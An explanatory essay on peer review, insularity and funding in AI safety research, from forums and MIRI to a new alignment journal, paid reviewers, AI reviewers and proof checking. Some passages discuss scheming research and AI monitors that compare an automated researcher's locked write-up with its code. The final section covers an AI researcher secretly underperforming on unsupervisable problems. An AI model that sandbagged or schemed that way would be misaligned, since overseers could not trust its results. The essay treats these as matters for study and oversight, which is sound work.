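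Most votes arrive soon after a post appears, before anyone can know whether its ideas will be useful. LessWrong therefore holds a review each December, in which users nominate posts from the previous calendar year, write new assessments of them and vote again. According to *Benito's Shortform Feed*, posts that pass appear in gold on their author's profile page. A year's delay gives people time to try an idea before they judge it, and journals have no regular equivalent. But users are unlikely to nominate a post that nobody noticed the first time, and the voters come from the same community.

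### What comments catch and what they miss

Comments can correct a mistake that a referee would have little reason to look for. In August 2022 a post urged alignment researchers to put their best forum work on arXiv, a public server where scientists share papers without waiting for peer review, and said that for some posts this could be as easy as making a PDF. Neel Nanda tried this with his analysis of "grokking", in which a neural network suddenly learns to solve a task properly long after memorising its training examples. The server's moderators rejected the PDF, and then rejected a second version that he had paid someone to format as a scientific paper.

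The post now includes a warning that even a well-formatted paper may not get in, with a link to the discussion. Some commenters on a later post, *Publish or perish*, were still arguing about whether the warning was clear enough.

Anyone could check that claim by submitting a paper. Checking a mathematical argument takes the right training and several days, and commenters have no duty to finish. Open Philanthropy commissioned someone to read MIRI's *Asymptotic Convergence* proof closely, and that reading revealed the gaps in it.

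Nobody seems to have counted how many forum posts receive expert criticism. Before the Alignment Forum opened, 34 people invited to test it predicted that together they would write about one post and three comments a day, and some of those comments would only be questions or thanks. *An alignment journal*, a plan for a new journal, calls the feedback on forums and other informal research "extremely uneven", with all but the most popular work often lacking deep expert review. People founding a journal have a reason to find fault with forums, but others have made similar complaints. Some of the most detailed criticism also happens in private documents before a post appears, so readers can't tell what the critics said or whether there were any.

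The closest figures are about papers. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its central claim. With so few papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28%. Nine of the ten discussed their own limitations, which is much easier than persuading someone else to check the work. Navaie coded the papers alone, as a pilot for a larger study, and chose papers on subjects such as interpretability and training on human preferences, not agent foundations.

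### Assumptions that insiders share

Some people in the field accept the charge of insularity. It came up in *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a series of interviews from 2023 and early 2024 that asked what mistakes the AI safety community had made. The most serious part of the charge is that a close community may never test the assumptions all its members share.

Holden Karnofsky, then at GiveWell, made this criticism in May 2012. His *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* explained why GiveWell would not recommend MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, to donors. The institute wanted to develop a theory of "Friendliness", which would specify a goal that a superintelligent AI could safely pursue. Karnofsky imagined that the institute had built such an AI, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument for its safety. He still put the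 chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

Karnofsky also thought the institute had assumed, without arguing for it, that advanced AI would be an agent with a goal of its own. Google Maps scores many routes and displays the best one, but leaves the user to decide whether to take it. Karnofsky thought a very advanced AI could work the same way, as a tool, and that this would be much safer. He could find almost nothing by the institute that addressed this possibility. Its supporters often referred him to a 2008 paper as evidence that advanced AI would have goals, but the paper defined AI as a system with goals, so it assumed what he was questioning.

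Karnofsky believed that the institute's habits made such gaps more likely. It had passed up chances to test itself, for example by inventing something harmless that outsiders would find impressive. He thought it was too inclined to hire and listen to people who shared its preconceptions. When others rejected its arguments, it often seemed to blame their reasoning instead of looking for weaknesses in its own.

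The usual reply to such critics is that they lack context. Karnofsky worried that this was true of him, and for a long time he gave his own objections little weight. He took them more seriously only after reading a large share of the institute's public writing and talking at length with its supporters and with informed people outside it. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, generally agreed that each complaint was either correct or had not been clearly answered in the institute's writing.

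The forum's reaction is evidence against the charge of insularity. LessWrong was full of the institute's supporters, yet Karnofsky's critique became the most upvoted article in the site's history, according to the AI Alignment Forum's *Holden Karnofsky*, and the institute's staff posted two replies. The critique was also harsher than most referee reports. Karnofsky cited a 2009 theft that cost the institute $118,803, more than a fifth of that year's budget, and argued that withholding donations from the institute would probably serve its mission better than donating.

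But popularity on a forum gave the criticism no power over the research. MIRI went on studying idealised agents for another twelve years. Karnofsky could influence MIRI's income, but even the funder he was running by 2016 supported it despite strong reservations. He had also warned readers in 2012 that he might not read all their comments, because so many people could write one in a few minutes.

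Neither side's assumptions have held up especially well. AI models now often work as agents, as they did for many entrants in ARC's contest, so relying on AI to remain a tool would have been a mistake. But companies produce these agents by training neural networks, not by writing down an explicit utility function of the kind the institute had in mind. Nobody commenting in 2012 could have settled the matter, because these systems did not exist yet.

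Critics have recently made a similar complaint about research on "scheming", in which an AI model secretly works against the people in charge of it. *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes a 2025 paper that compares this research with attempts to teach apes language about 50 years ago, when researchers let their hopes affect how they interpreted the animals' behaviour. According to the 2025 paper, most claims about scheming come from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected very powerful AI to arrive soon. These critics take the risk seriously and want stricter experiments, which is a better remedy than simply adding outsiders, because an academic who had always thought the risk absurd would also be biased.

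### A private vocabulary

Posts on these forums often assume that readers know years of earlier discussion. David Krueger, an academic who works on AI safety, complained about this in *Publish or perish* in March 2023. He had been urging researchers outside universities to write for machine learning conferences. They told him that they could already talk to everyone they wanted to, didn't know how to write such papers, and were too busy. Krueger suggested that funders make funding conditional on work that outsiders could read.

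Krueger also wondered whether not publishing in academic venues protected researchers from competition, since newcomers would have to come to them to learn the subject. Several commenters objected that anyone can follow a link to a forum post and read it for free, while many journals charge for access. They thought it more likely that people avoided writing papers because it was boring and frustrating. Krueger answered that he was describing an effect of the researchers' behaviour, not accusing them of bad motives.

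One commenter defended specialist language by comparing alignment with climate science. The commenter argued that climate modellers should spend most of their time improving their models with other modellers, in whatever terms suit them, and let others explain the results. The commenter also thought that aiming for a machine learning conference would cut some people's useful research by half or more. The point about time is fair, but outsiders can compare a climate model's forecasts with measured temperatures. They have no such check on most work in agent foundations, so they lose much more when they can't follow the argument.

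Academic writing can be just as hard for outsiders to read. When a social scientists' study of the AI safety community was linked on LessWrong, a reader complained of large blocks of text and had trouble finding the main point. Universities also have bad incentives. Commenters on *Publish or perish* mentioned researchers who chase fashionable topics or exaggerate how original their results are. One commenter, who worked on neuroscience and alignment, sometimes contacted authors after studying their published papers closely. Some replied that he might be the first person to have read the paper in detail, apart from their collaborators and referees.

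Another commenter, who wrote for both journals and forums, said that writing for reviewers forced him to think more clearly. He thought people on forums could easily believe they were making progress when a referee would quickly have shown that their work was incomplete or repeated something already published.

Turning a forum post into a paper can take 100 hours or more. Scott Garrabrant's post on Goodhart's law took about 100 more hours to extend and convert. The resulting paper received seven citations in its first year and about 50 after that. A post on why people work on agent foundations took roughly 100 to 150 hours to convert, and the paper had no citations yet when its authors gave these figures in 2022.

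That is two to four weeks of full-time work per paper. Not every post is worth that much work, but it is a small part of an agenda that runs for years. A funder could pay for those weeks, or for a professional writer to help, without making the whole grant depend on publication as Krueger proposed.

### The same people research, review and fund

The members of this community also fund, hire and assess one another. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues described how these roles fit together in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). By "epistemic culture" they mean the values and methods a group shares for producing knowledge. They examined four of the community's activities: running forums and giving career advice, forecasting the progress of AI, writing research papers, and holding prize competitions.

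Ahmed and colleagues argue that these activities reinforce one another. In their imagined example, a computer science student joins a discussion group, reads the online forums and decides on a career in AI safety. The student then gets a job building language models and spends free time reading safety research on the same forums. At each stage, the community that introduced the student to ideas about AI safety also supplies much of the evidence about whether those ideas are right.

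Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the study grew out of the sudden arrival of money from Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur later convicted of fraud. His FTX Future Fund paid some computer science professors to take a semester off teaching, and she said they treated the money as an ordinary grant without looking into the ideas behind it. She had also met people who didn't agree with everything in effective altruism but liked the community.

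The study gives a plausible explanation of how a community can keep renewing its own beliefs. It does not measure how often that happens, and it deliberately leaves out other research communities, so it can't show whether AI safety is more closed than, say, string theory. It appeared in a journal issue whose editors had gathered papers on power in the AI industry that were struggling to find a publisher. Contributors helped review one another's work, so the study's reviewers were close to its subject and point of view, though that does not make it wrong.

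*The perils of AI safety's insularity* gives more specific examples. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, began as a project of ARC and has hired people from AI companies and from Coefficient Giving. Researchers, funders and company staff in the San Francisco area are often close friends or partners. Alex Altair, who was choosing applicants for his research team, Dovetail, said that when he already knows someone "it's just so much easier". Transformer, which published the article, disclosed in it that it gets most of its own funding from Coefficient Giving.

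Some overlap is unavoidable in a small field. Academics also often marry each other and review grant applications from people they know. Transformer's sources generally thought that people handled their conflicts of interest in good faith, but good faith does not make their judgments independent. If ten influential people like a research agenda, they might all vote for it on the forum, one might recommend it to a funder, and another might hire a student to work on it. A donor might then count the popular post, the grant and the growing team as three separate signs of quality, even though all of them came from the same ten people.

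Donors can partly correct for this by asking who made each judgment and whether that person had already supported the work, but only critics from outside the group can supply the missing judgments.

### Work that each side misses

Researchers who mostly read forums may spend months on something that academics already know. Transformer describes frustration among specialists in natural language processing, who complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore the main conferences and "reinvent" existing methods. A reader replied in the comments that most researchers in the MATS training programme do publish at main conferences, and that the exceptions were doing work that academics would not find interesting.

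Academics miss work on forums as well. A former research consultant who summarised evidence for companies and governments said that the searches for these summaries almost always excluded anything not in Google Scholar or similar databases. A correct result posted only on a forum could therefore have no influence on relevant policy.

Even published safety research can remain separate from neighbouring fields such as AI ethics, which deals mainly with present harms like biased decisions. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller analysed 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, and that 5% of the papers provided more than 85% of the connections between the two fields.

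Roytburg and Miller left out preprints and forum posts, so these figures do not measure the distance between forums and universities. The 83.1% figure also makes the boundary between the fields look sharper than it is. They classified papers by keywords, and 51% of the authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields. A lot of safety research does pass peer review, since 2,874 of the papers were about safety alone, but most of it is probably closer to ordinary machine learning than to agent foundations.

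### Whether the gap has narrowed

AI safety and universities have grown closer in the past few years, at least for experimental work. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". By late 2025 Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, was calling safety a "super, super hot topic" among students. Applications to MATS had risen about twentyfold in three years. A later comment on *Publish or perish* reported "significant movement" towards academic publishing over the previous two years.

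The number of safety and ethics papers that Roytburg and Miller found at conferences grew from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024. Part of that increase must come from the overall growth of AI research. The 2025 total is lower, but it does not yet include NeurIPS or ICML.

Academic theorists have started to enter the field too, including the physicists Silverstein and Ganguli, with their Alignment Project grant, and the mathematician Tsimerman, with his new institute. They know results and methods that forum regulars may never have seen. They also have reputations in other subjects, so they risk little by telling an alignment group that its problem is badly posed.

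It is too early to know whether they will. Most of the evidence so far shows academics joining the field, and a new grant or institute shows interest in alignment but doesn't test any existing agenda. Some newcomers also depend on the same funding, since Coefficient Giving is paying for Tsimerman's institute. Better evidence would be a published criticism by one of these theorists that led a group such as ARC to drop or change part of its agenda.

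## Paid reviewers, a dedicated journal and machine-checked proofs

Commenters on a forum have no duty to finish reading a long proof, and the academics best able to check it may never see it. The organisers of ILIAD, a conference series on the mathematics of alignment, have tried to bring back expert review by recruiting referees who know the subject, and since 2025 they have offered to pay them. AI systems can now write checkable proofs, review papers and carry out some alignment research, so the field may soon need human referees for different tasks.

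### From conference papers to a journal

About 120 people attended the first ILIAD conference in Berkeley in 2024, and the organisers published nine papers from it the following year. They wrote in *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025) that the process had taken more than eight months and that they thought it should take two at most. They had also randomly assigned each author two other submissions to review, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise.

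Much larger venues have similar problems. AAAI, a major AI conference, received nearly 29,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before, and tripled its reviewing committee to 28,000 people, according to *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026). The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) gave up its single yearly deadline in October, explaining that venues that assign all their reviewers at once end up choosing them by availability and not necessarily by expertise.

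The ILIAD organisers offered $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one for their second issue, which came from the ODYSSEY conference of August 2025. One reviewer of each accepted paper could earn another $100 for writing a reviewer abstract, a short public guide to the paper. Papers averaged 2.5 reviews at about $300 each, and the total cost was roughly $850 per paper. The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to answer the authors after the conference. The conference had also set a deadline, so the organisers could not tell how much the money had helped. By April 2026 they had not yet paid the reviewers or asked them what they thought of the scheme.

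That month the Alignment Journal, which builds on these experiments, published its plans and its complaints about existing venues. Traditional journals are slow and often unfamiliar with the problems that motivate alignment research. Machine learning conferences overvalue short-term capability gains and rely on rushed reviewers. Workshops filter papers poorly and don't give authors a formal publication. Forums are fast, but few posts get deep expert review. The founders preferred a journal to another conference because authors could submit at any time and editors could recruit reviewers from neighbouring fields.

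*The Alignment Journal* opened to all authors on 22 October 2026 (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 2026). Its home page that day listed four papers under review and no accepted ones. The editors had filled three of the nine reviewer places, and two papers had no reviewers yet. It is too early to judge the journal, but the payments are supposed to make it easier to recruit willing experts.

### Which papers qualify

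The Alignment Journal has three main criteria. A paper's claims must be correct, it must improve principled understanding of intelligent systems, and it should be the most useful thing that at least a few people working on alignment could read now. The last criterion comes closer to testing relevance than most journals' criteria do. But a paper could meet it because twenty people who share a research agenda want to read the latest work on it, and none of the criteria requires the agenda itself to make AI systems safer.

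The journal concentrates on foundational work, meaning claims that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. Examples include theorems, impossibility results and conceptual arguments "precise enough to be wrong". Agent foundations research fits this focus well. The journal probably suits ARC's theorems better than the DeepMind team's tests of sparse autoencoders, which depended on particular models and prompts. However, its scope also includes rigorous experiments on misalignment in the most advanced systems.

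The journal is also asking for more negative results, including counterexamples, refutations and attempts to formalise an idea that failed for a reason the researchers can explain. MIRI never published a technical account of why its 2017 project failed. MIRI might have kept such an account secret anyway, but a journal like this would have given the researchers somewhere to publish it, and reviewers might have helped outsiders work out whether the project failed because the theory was wrong or because MIRI carried it out badly.

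Work that reviewers can't assess is harder to accommodate. Jess Riedel, one of the two managing editors, said the editors have to ask whether reviewers could meaningfully improve a type of work. He also thought there was no point in starting a journal that excluded "the sort of work that actually matters". Both concerns are reasonable, but they can conflict. If the editors choose subjects mainly by whether they can find competent referees, authors will have another reason to avoid the problems that Wentworth thinks the field neglects.

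### What a reviewer abstract tells a funder

Under the draft rules, reviewers stay anonymous during the review, and their discussion with the authors is confidential. If the journal accepts the paper, it publishes the reviewers' names by default. One reviewer writes the reviewer abstract (now called a "review summary"), which describes the paper's strengths, weaknesses, assumptions and relation to earlier work. Under the ODYSSEY instructions, the abstract was to be 150 to 500 words long, and reviewers were to describe a weakness explicitly instead of giving an overall verdict.

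One of the ODYSSEY papers shows how this works for agent foundations. Abram Demski, a former member of MIRI's team, studied whether an agent that uses updateless decision theory would want to change how it makes decisions. Such an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before it observed anything. Demski defined a class of "fair" decision problems, which penalise an agent only for its pattern of decisions. He proved that in some of these problems the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as it trusts itself to follow its own advice. A second theorem gives conditions under which that trust is justified.

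The reviewer, Daniel Herrmann, wrote that the theorems rely on strong assumptions, and that readers hoping for new mathematics might find the proofs "anticlimactic". One assumption is that different instances of the agent can recognise one another and coordinate. Herrmann thought the definition of fairness might be the more significant contribution, because researchers could use an agreed definition to compare decision theories. But he noted that Demski had designed the framework to prove results about updateless theory, so it was less suited to comparing that theory with its rivals.

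When Demski's next paper appears, a donor who can't follow the proofs can still ask whether it drops any of those assumptions, and whether anyone has used the definition of fairness to compare rival theories. A list of accepted papers would not help answer either question.

However, only accepted papers get a reviewer abstract, and authors who can't agree on the wording may withdraw the paper, in which case nothing appears. The most damaging criticism will therefore usually stay private. Outsiders will see that a paper was under review and never came out, but not why. Open Philanthropy's 2016 exercise was more informative because it published harsh reviews of MIRI's papers as well as favourable ones. The journal also admits that an anonymous reviewer could unfairly block a good paper without readers ever knowing who did it.

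### What a review would earn

The April draft set out a pay scale that the founders expected to adjust:

payment = q × ($100 + $20 × pages) + $100 × weeks early + abstract bonus

Here q is 1 for a standard review and 2 for an excellent one. The page count excludes appendices, and the nominal deadline is four weeks. The reviewer who writes the abstract gets an extra $300.

| Review | Calculation | Payment |
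|---|---|---|
| Standard, 20 pages, one week early | $500 + $100 | $600 |
| Excellent, 20 pages, on time | 2 × $500 | $1,000 |
| Excellent, 20 pages, two weeks early, with the abstract | 2 × $500 + $200 + $300 | $1,500 |
| Standard, 40 pages, on time | $900 | $900 |

The October home page promised payment and a bonus for early reviews but gave no amounts. The draft offers reviewers more than The Unjournal does, which evaluates research in public and pays $100 to $300 plus $100 for promptness, according to *For prospective evaluators*.

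The founders expected to spend about $3,000 per paper on reviewers. They estimated that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, so review would add 1.5% to 6% to the cost. That is a small amount for a funder to pay for a careful outside reading, but it may not buy enough time to check a difficult proof. At $150 an hour, a rate Anthropic's researchers have paid experienced people for ideas about AI safety, $600 covers four hours and $1,500 covers ten.

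For a 20-page paper, an excellent review earns $500 more than a standard one, while finishing a week early earns only $100, so the pay scale rewards thoroughness more than speed. It may also give reviewers a slight incentive to favour acceptance, because they can't earn the $300 for writing an abstract if the journal rejects the paper. The journal could remove this incentive by also paying someone to write a private summary of each rejected paper.

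The founders listed several other risks. Reviewers may quarrel with editors over whether their work was excellent, or suspect that pay depends on a favourable verdict. Editors may be generous to their friends. Some people can't accept the money, including many government researchers and foreign students, though they could direct it to a charity. Academics may see the scheme as "just another way for researchers to pocket philanthropic money".

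### Donors on both sides of the review

That last suspicion is hard to dismiss entirely, because philanthropy pays for the journal too. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, provided its first year's funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave extra support, and NTT Research, where Riedel works, gave in-kind support. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also recommended a grant in 2025 to the group of Vanessa Kosoy, one of the journal's eight senior editors. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, is on the journal's advisory board.

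None of this shows that anyone will treat a paper unfairly. The advisers don't normally handle papers, and some of them may hear complaints against editors. The senior editors also include people with established academic careers, such as Andrew Saxe of University College London and Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford. The board is broader than the group that judged MIRI's relevance in 2016, whose four advisers had all co-written a rival set of research problems.

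But a donor could easily pay for a research group, help pay for the journal that reviews its work, and then count an accepted paper as outside evidence. This matters less when reviewers are checking proofs, because a referee who finds a false lemma can show it to anyone. It matters more when they are judging whether a paper is worth an alignment researcher's time, which is a matter of opinion that people who depend on the same donors may share. In April the journal had not yet settled its policy on conflicts of interest. A useful rule would be to print each paper's funders beside the journal's, and to require at least one reviewer with no recent funding from any of them.

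### AI systems as reviewers

AI models can already do part of a referee's job for far less money. The AAAI conference gave each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review one clearly labelled AI review, without a score or a recommendation. According to the Alignment Journal, this cost less than $1 per paper and took under 24 hours. In 5,834 survey responses, people rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures, and finding technical errors was one of the AI's biggest advantages. The AI reviews were weaker on novelty and significance. Nearly half the reviewers said the AI had missed things a human would catch, and only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation.

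Later models do better. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared reviews by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 with 134 human reviews of 124 papers. The human reviewers were well-paid experts, and 88% of the authors who answered a survey rated the human reviews as high or very high in quality. An AI judge from a different company preferred the AI reviews on every criterion, and so did former journal editors who read a sample. The AI reviews also made incorrect claims at about a third of the rate of the human reviews.

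These results weaken the case for paying people only to find mistakes, but they are less informative about whether research is worth continuing. The human reviews came from a service for university faculty who want advice before submitting a paper to a journal, and the service told reviewers not to focus on whether a paper met a journal's standard. King and Worthington also did not measure whether the AI reviews led to better papers. A model can list every weakness in a proof about idealised agents without giving a donor any reason to think the proof matters.

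The Alignment Journal plans to let authors and reviewers use AI freely. It may also give reviewers a specialised AI report, at around $30 per paper, but only after they have written their own reviews, so that they don't all start from the same opinion. If the AI report finds most of the technical errors, editors could ask paid reviewers to spend their few hours on the paper's assumptions and its claim of relevance.

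### What a proof checker can settle

For mathematics, a computer can go further and certify that a proof is correct. Someone writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a formal language called Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. AI systems can now write such proofs for research-level mathematics. In 2016, one of three published reviews identified the gaps in MIRI's *Asymptotic Convergence* proof. Lean would not have accepted the proof until someone had filled those gaps.

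The check covers only the theorem as written. Suppose a group proves that every agent meeting three conditions will accept shutdown, but no agent could meet all three at once. The theorem is true and Lean would accept it, but it gives no information about shutdown. A person still has to read the definitions and judge whether they describe the intended problem. The 2016 reviewers did this when they questioned whether MIRI had chosen the right properties to prove.

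One of the first papers under review at the Alignment Journal, *Delegating Authorization to Misaligned Agents*, can illustrate the difference between a correct theorem and a relevant one. It asks when a panel of AI reviewers can safely approve another AI system's actions, even if no reviewer shares the owner's goals. In a simple case, an owner wants software to be both fast and secure, and values a change by

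2 × (gain in speed) + 3 × (gain in security)

If one reviewer approves only changes that make the software faster, and the other approves only changes that make it more secure, any change that both approve must be good for the owner. But if a single approval is enough, the first reviewer could pass a change that makes the software slightly faster and much less secure.

The paper's theorem covers panels of any size that tolerate k disapprovals. Such a panel is safe exactly when, after removing any k reviewers, the owner's goal is still a weighted sum of the remaining reviewers' goals, with no negative weights. (The exact condition also allows an added term that is never negative for any available action.) If the authors wrote this in Lean, a computer could confirm it. Whether real AI models have stable goals that combine in this way, and whether they would vote honestly, are questions that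 need evidence from outside the proof. The paper analyses strategic voting and also reports experiments of this kind, in which a panel of existing models stayed reliable without any single aligned member.

Quick, reliable proofs also change what a funder can learn about progress from a theorem. In 2016 the reviewers judged MIRI partly by how long an expert or a graduate student would have needed to get the same results. That comparison is much less informative if an AI system can find the proof overnight, and a group on a poor agenda could now produce correct theorems with little effort. But false conjectures should be refuted sooner. An OpenAI model has already refuted one of ARC's. Before a group gives its next conjecture to an AI system, a funder could ask the group to write down the conjecture and how a proof or a disproof would change its plans.

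### Alignment research with a score

AI systems can also do experimental alignment research if a benchmark measures success. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, used Claude Opus 4.8 to look for training methods to correct ten faults in small language models, such as deception, flattery and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five automated researchers worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read earlier work, proposed methods, trained a model for about 30 minutes at a time and shared their results.

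For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that rises from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to a perfect score of 1. They combined results from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies n results together and takes the nth root. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third therefore scores zero, rather than the 53% an ordinary average would give. They also kept one benchmark hidden from the AI researchers and rejected methods that significantly reduced general ability.

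The top method for each of the ten faults beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, and the methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the faults, 28 experienced human researchers each had up to eight hours to propose ideas. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The AI cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the computing power for training. But the comparison favoured the AI, because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the winning AI method was the best of roughly 150.

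Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because benchmarks for them already existed. They named ELK as an example of alignment work that is hard to supervise. A benchmark's makers need to know the right answers, but the important cases in ELK are those in which they could be fooled. Even on measurable problems, improving the score on only one benchmark did not produce a method that worked more generally. The results strengthen the argument for moving human researchers to problems without good benchmarks, since AI can do more of the other work cheaply, but they don't show that any particular agenda on those problems deserves funding.

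Chen and colleagues also required each of their AI researchers to explain its method and the reasons for it in a short paper before training a model. The system then locked the text, so nobody could change the explanation to fit the result. A separate AI monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if they differed in any important way. A human theory group could lock a similar statement of what it expects to prove and why that would matter.

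### When an AI researcher holds back

These safeguards are mainly meant to catch false successes, which are harder to spot without a benchmark. Chen and colleagues cite an argument that an automated researcher can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because human judgement is flawed and people miss its errors.

An AI system doing research might also do worse work than it could, without saying so. If it spends a month on a conjecture and proves nothing, the conjecture may be false or very hard, or the system may not have tried properly. Lean can reject an invalid proof, but it can't show whether the system could have found a valid one. A research group could test whether the system is holding back by giving it problems that the group has already solved but not published. But the system could do well on these and still hold back on a problem like ELK, where nobody has an answer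 to compare with its own.
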